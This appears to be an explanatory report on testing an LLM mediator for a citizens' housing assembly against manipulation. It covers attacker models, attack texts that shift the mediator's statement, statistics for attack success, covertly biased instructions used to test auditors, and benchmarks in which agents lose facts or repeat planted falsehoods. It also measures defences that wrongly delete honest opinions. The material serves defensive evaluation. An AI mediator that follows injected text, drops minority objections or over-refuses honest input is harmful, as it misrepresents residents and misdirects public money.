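Suppose a city plans a citizens' assembly on housing. Sixty residents, drawn by lot, will advise on how to divide £40 million between new council homes, repairs to existing ones and help for homeless people. They will write opinions at six tables of ten. An LLM mediator will draft a statement for each table, then merge the six into one. The residents will vote on the merged statement before it goes to the council.

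### A test in seven steps

1. Before anyone runs the system, the city publishes what the statement has to preserve, since different standards can give opposite verdicts on the same attack. Here, the statement must recommend a division of the money, report any objection that at least 12 of the 60 residents share, and keep the facts on an agreed list, such as the number of families waiting for a council home.
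2. The testers name the attackers and what each can reach. A resident can write one opinion and one critique. A building company can coach several residents. The housing department, which operates the system, can change the question and the instructions, and the supplier can change the model.
3. The testers collect honest opinions from volunteers and run the mediator on them many times without an attack. These runs show how much the statement varies by chance, and how often it meets the standard when everyone is honest. Some groups should be evenly divided, because those are the easiest to attack.
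4. The testers attack the complete system with its defences switched on. They start with known methods, then let skilled attackers study the defences and design new ones.
5. People who don't know which runs contained an attack score the statements. A language model can help, but not the one that labels opinions for the mediator, or the mediator and the test could share a mistake.
6. The city compares the scores with pass marks that it published along with the standard. The system has to pass on every measurement, because a low rate of reversed statements doesn't make up for missing minority views.
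7. The testers repeat the test whenever anyone changes the model, the instructions, the detector or the counting rule. They also rerun a few fixed cases on each day of the assembly, since a supplier may change a model without telling its customers.

Neither the housing department nor the supplier should run the test. As Weinberg argues, public bodies usually lack the staff to evaluate such systems, so the city would probably have to hire a university or an audit firm. The testers should keep some of their attacks secret from the developers, who could otherwise train the system to resist those texts and little else.

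### What to measure

The pass marks in this table are invented, and a real city might want stricter ones.

| Measurement | What the testers count | Example of a pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Change of direction | Attacks that change which of the three uses gets the most money | Under 1% of attacks, beyond chance variation |
| Lost views and facts | Required objections and facts that honest runs include but attacked runs leave out | Under 1% of attacks remove any of them |
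| Shift in the final decision | Money that moves between uses when the residents vote | Under £1 million on average |
| Over-refusal | Honest opinions that the defence deletes or distorts | Under 1%, and no higher for one side than another |
| Excess influence | The shift an attack causes, minus the shift an honest opinion of the same stance causes | Under one percentage point |

Chance variation affects several of these. For example, the 15% over-refusal that Gudiño-Rosero found includes any cases in which two runs of the undefended model would have differed anyway. If that happened 10% of the time, the defence would be responsible for much less than 15%, so testers also need to measure how often undefended runs differ.

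Excess influence is the effect an attack has beyond the ordinary effect of having an opinion. Suppose testers keep nine residents' opinions fixed and change only the tenth. When the tenth resident has no preference, the statements give new homes 40% of the money on average. An honest opinion in favour of new homes raises this share to 43%, and an attack text with the same aim raises it to 52%.

excess influence = (52 − 40) − (43 − 40) = 9 percentage points

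Any resident with that view would have had three of the attack's twelve points of influence. The other nine points are worth £3.6 million. The 40 cancels out of the sum, so the result doesn't depend on what the tenth resident would otherwise have written. The misalignment rate does depend on this, because the attack text replaces an honest opinion, and losing that opinion can by itself change the statement.

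A single honest opinion is a poor comparison for the attack text, since some people argue better than others. The testers could use 30 honest opinions in favour of new homes, all about as long as the attack text. If the attack shifts no more money than the most persuasive of these, it is hard to distinguish its effect from the effect of good writing.

Other attackers need a different comparison. A resident who exaggerates in plain words has about as much influence as someone who sincerely holds the exaggerated view, so the testers should compare the influence of the exaggerated opinion with that of the resident's true opinion. For an attacker with many identities, they should compare the combined influence of all the fake opinions with that of the one opinion the attacker was entitled to submit.

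Testers can measure most of this by running software, but only people can show how the final vote would change. Parisi and colleagues used a standard formula to plan their charity experiments. If the same groups decide both with and without an attack, a test that has an 80% chance of detecting a real shift at the usual 5% significance level needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

groups, where d is the average shift divided by its standard deviation across groups. A small effect (d = 0.2) takes 196 groups, which is 1,960 people at tables of ten. A medium effect (d = 0.5) takes 32 groups. The same group can't decide one question twice with a fresh mind, so the testers would need similar questions in random order, much as Parisi and colleagues gave each group three different sets of charities.

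### Why approval and agreement are poor substitutes

Asking residents whether they liked the process, or checking whether their views ended up closer together, would be easier but would have missed the problem in the charity experiments, where facilitators shifted money without significantly changing agreement. Participants reported more trust in the process under the conditions where those shifts occurred. They also preferred Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini as facilitators to Claude 4.5 Haiku, although those two wrote more than twice as many words and participants sent fewer messages with them. Parisi and colleagues recommend separately measuring agreement, the decision, the course of the discussion and participants' impressions.

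Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, similarly argues that high rankings of the Habermas Machine's statements show that participants found them acceptable, but not whether participants reasoned their way to common ground or the model found wording that nobody minded. This is slightly unfair to the 2024 study, which also compared people's positions before and after deliberation, though a change of position doesn't reveal its cause either.

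### How many failed attacks are enough?

Suppose the testers try n attacks and all of them fail. If each attack had a probability p of success, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. When that chance is 5% or less, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below p.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Attacks needed if none succeeds | Attacks needed if one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
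| Success rate under 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Success rate under 1% | 299 | 473 |

An attack success rate of 1% may still be too high, because an attacker who makes 100 independent tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). To keep that chance below 5%, the success rate per try would have to be below about one in 1,950, and it takes about 5,800 failed attacks in a row to establish that.

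The calculation assumes that the test attacks are independent, and attacks on the same question are not. In simulated deliberations on 12 topics, Flechtner reports that about 11% of the variation in one measure came from the topic. If the housing test had the same correlation, with m attacks on each of k questions, the results would be worth roughly

k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × 0.11)

independent attacks. The city might try 30 attacks on each of ten questions, 300 in all. They would be worth about 72, which supports a claim of under 5% but not one of under 1%. Gudiño-Rosero's tests of how vulnerable models are to prompt injection compared 35,521 pairs of statements, but these came from only 62 policy questions. By the same formula, they would be worth about 560 independent comparisons. Adding questions would improve such a test far more than adding runs.

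Developers can also pass by repeating the test. If 5% of attacks succeed against a system, it has about a 5% chance of surviving 59 attacks. If a developer tests 14 equally weak versions once each, there is an even chance that at least one passes. The city should therefore require a record of every test, including failures.

These limits apply only to attacks drawn at random from the same pool as the test attacks, so they don't cover an adaptive attacker, who searches for attacks that work. Suppose an attacker could write 10,000 different texts, of which 50 always work and the rest never do. The average success rate is 0.5%, and 299 random attempts have a 22% chance of missing all 50. A tester who then reported a rate under 1% would be right, but an attacker who found one of the 50 would succeed every time.

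For adaptive attackers, the testers can report how much effort it took to break the system. They could give ten skilled people a copy of it, a week and 1,000 attempts each, then publish how many succeeded and how quickly. If nobody succeeds, the city learns that the system withstood that much effort. The city would be wise to assume that a company with millions at stake could try harder.

### Testing the operator

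To find out whether the housing department has biased the result, testers need its exact settings and a complete log of its runs so they can rerun the system, changing one setting at a time, as researchers did with Grok.

They could also swap "new homes" and "repairs" throughout the question and the opinions. A neutral mediator should swap its recommendation too. If it gives new homes 50% of the money in the original but gives repairs only 42% after the swap, it probably favours new homes. This works best with preferences stated without reasons, because some reasons, such as a leaking roof, make sense for repairs but not for new homes.

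Comparing the department's system with other mediators can reveal a bias that no single setting explains. The testers would give the same opinions to the department's system, several other models and experienced human mediators. They would include humans because models often share biases. People from each side would then judge the statements without knowing who or what wrote them. Parisi and colleagues similarly showed participants labels such as "Facilitator 1" instead of describing how each facilitator worked. They also varied the model and the instructions in separate experiments, which makes it easier to find the cause of a shift.

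The auditors should be tested too. Someone could prepare ten pairs of mediators and secretly add a biased instruction to one mediator in each pair. An auditor guessing at random would identify the biased mediator in nine or more pairs only about 1% of the time. If the auditors do no better than guessing, their failure to find bias in the real system is little evidence that it is unbiased.

### What existing benchmarks measure

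Three benchmarks cover parts of this test, but none attacks a mediator that writes a statement for a group of people.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tests whether chatbots influence people the way good deliberation does. It uses the deliberative poll as its standard. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens answers a survey, studies balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and answers the survey again. In the study, 4,088 Americans each chatted with one of six models, mostly about policy proposals. The 65 proposals came from four earlier polls. A control group talked about travel.

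On average, opinions shifted in similar directions to those in the polls, while the control group showed no such pattern. Unlike the polls, however, the chats did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans. This is fairly good evidence that ordinary chatbots don't shift people's opinions in strange directions. It is weaker evidence about mediators, because each person chatted alone, nobody wrote a group statement and nobody attacked the system. A manipulated model could also score well if the attacker wanted what deliberation would have favoured anyway. Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match the polls.

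(Another benchmark has the same name. Kaushal and Singh (2025), in *DeliberationBench*, test whether several models that deliberate together give better answers than the best single response from a pool.)

DelibSim, which *Can LLMs deliberate?* introduces, simulates whole discussions. Five AI agents discuss a topic from a real citizens' assembly for two rounds and complete a survey before and after. One measure scores how respectful and well justified their contributions are. Another, the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), checks whether people who share reasons also share conclusions. For each pair of participants, it compares how closely their ratings of the arguments correlate with how closely their rankings of the policies correlate:

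DRI = 1 − 2 × (average difference between the two correlations)

Two people who disagree about everything can still score well, provided that their disagreement over policy matches their disagreement over reasons.

Across 1,980 runs, 1,320 of which included a discussion, the agents' contributions scored 2.94 out of 4 for quality, compared with 2.98 for people in a European deliberative poll. Their DRI rose by only 0.029 even when the instructions explained what good deliberation involves, compared with 0.099 in human assemblies. The agents' views were also less diverse at the start, with survey answers about a third as far apart as those in human groups (6.5 against 18.8). The models date from late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

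DelibSim includes no attackers, no human participants and no group statement to distort. DRI could be useful in the housing test, but it would not detect an attack that changed everyone's reasons and conclusions in the same direction. The two would still match, and the score might even rise.

DelibTrace comes closest to measuring lost facts. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to break the background to an issue into short, checkable facts and mark those whose omission could change someone's judgment. They divided the facts among AI agents with opposing views, let the agents talk for three rounds, and checked which facts still appeared in any agent's answer. The material came from 710 personal moral disputes and 1,044 news articles.

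Between 22% and 72% of the critical facts disappeared, depending on the model and on which agents could talk to each other, while the agents' positions grew more alike. Conversation caused much of the loss. On the news articles, GPT-4.1 agents lost 68% of the critical facts in an open discussion but 19% over three rounds without contact. GPT-5 judged that the surviving facts, taken together, would give a reader the wrong idea of the issue in 58% of the news cases and 65% of the moral disputes.

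In DelibTrace, Wan and colleagues also tested an attack by giving one agent false information and an opposing view. The final outputs repeated the falsehood in 58.9% of cases, even though GPT-4.1 recognised every falsehood when it could read the full article. Only 19.3% of the critical facts survived, which they compare with 46.5% without the attacker. But 46.5% matches their result for moral disputes, and their main result for news was 32.2%, so the attacker probably did less additional damage than the comparison suggests.

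The agents in DelibTrace talk to each other with no mediator. Some of the loss may also be harmless, because any summary leaves things out. Which facts are critical is a matter of judgment, too. Human checkers agreed with GPT-5's labels about 77% of the time and often disagreed with one another. The housing assembly could use the method, but people from each side should approve the list of facts before the test begins.

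### Can simulated residents replace real ones?

Language models' answers are poor evidence of what real residents would think, even though the models can play thousands of residents cheaply. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) gave models 640 detailed Korean personas and compared their answers with national surveys. One question asked whether housing policy should loosen the income limits on home loans or reserve more new homes for newly-weds and families. Almost all the personas (98%) chose looser limits, compared with 53% of real respondents. The average gap across eight questions was 31 percentage points.

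Many of the agents switched sides during a discussion, but in five of six models, the groups' final positions were nearly the same when agents couldn't see one another's messages. So if simulated residents change their minds after an attack, a tester can't assume that the attack persuaded them. The test needs a comparison in which the same agents answer again without seeing the attack.

Jang and colleagues also recreated a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors, with agents based on real respondents' records. Among panel members who took a side, support for finishing the reactors barely moved during the final session, from 59.3% to 59.2%. With all six models, a majority of the agents opposed finishing them after the simulated discussion. The simulation was much more limited than the real session, which lasted three days and included experts, but the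 agents had differed from the panel before any discussion began.

Simulated residents are still useful for finding attacks, because a text that distorts the mediator's statement does so whether people or models wrote the other opinions. Testers should use opinions written by people to estimate how often attacks would work. They also need people to read the distorted statements to learn whether residents would notice the distortion and vote them down.

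### Is it acceptable to attack a real assembly?

Attacking the housing assembly itself would be hard to justify. A successful attack could redirect public money based on a statement that misrepresents the residents. If the testers revealed the attack afterwards, people might reject the honest parts of the result too.

A rehearsal avoids most of this. Volunteers would agree beforehand to join sessions that might include an attack, without knowing which sessions would, and the testers would explain everything at the end. But volunteers with nothing at stake may read less carefully or compromise more easily than residents whose rents depend on the outcome.

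The testers could also wait until the assembly has finished and attack a copy of the system that uses the residents' real opinions. That would show how the attack would have changed the statement, but not how the residents would have voted on the changed version. The testers would need each resident's permission, because an opinion about housing can reveal debts, illness or a family dispute, and removing the name may not hide who wrote it.

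Publishing a detailed report can also teach others how to attack. Wan and colleagues published overall results for their hostile agent but withheld detailed attack examples. The city could do the same and give the attack texts only to the supplier and a few independent testers, who could confirm the results.

### Which official standards apply?

No official standard seems to cover the manipulation of an LLM mediator, but several apply to parts of the problem. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are developing a series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119. Under its overview (ISO/IEC, 2025), testers choose their methods according to a system's risks. Another part, which had reached a final draft (ISO/IEC, 2026), covers checking whether AI systems meet their requirements, including how they interact with other components.

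The most relevant part of the ISO/IEC 42119 series concerns red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. According to its scope (ISO/IEC, 2025), it will cover how to identify risks and how to plan and carry out such tests on any kind of AI. A companion ISO/IEC project concerns the quality of systems that turn written prompts into text, which would include most LLM mediators. *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), by the testing and certification company SGS, listed both as under development in January 2026.

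The city could use these documents to organise a test, but they don't explain what makes a housing statement fair. Standards for citizens' assemblies come closer to explaining this. The *Draft citizens’ assembly standards for comment* call for an external evaluation, a survey of members on whether the facilitation was impartial and the evidence balanced, and, where relevant, a minority report. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, issued standards for running assemblies in 2020 and guidelines for evaluating them in 2021, according to DemocracyNext's *Deliberative Muscles & AI*.

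A minority report would be particularly useful against manipulation, because dissenting residents could write it without the mediator. Surveys of members are weaker evidence, for the same reasons that other satisfaction scores are. The city would have to combine the two kinds of standard itself and write the combined standard into its contract with the supplier. The contract would also have to include access to logs, notice of every change to the model, and the right to publish a failed test.
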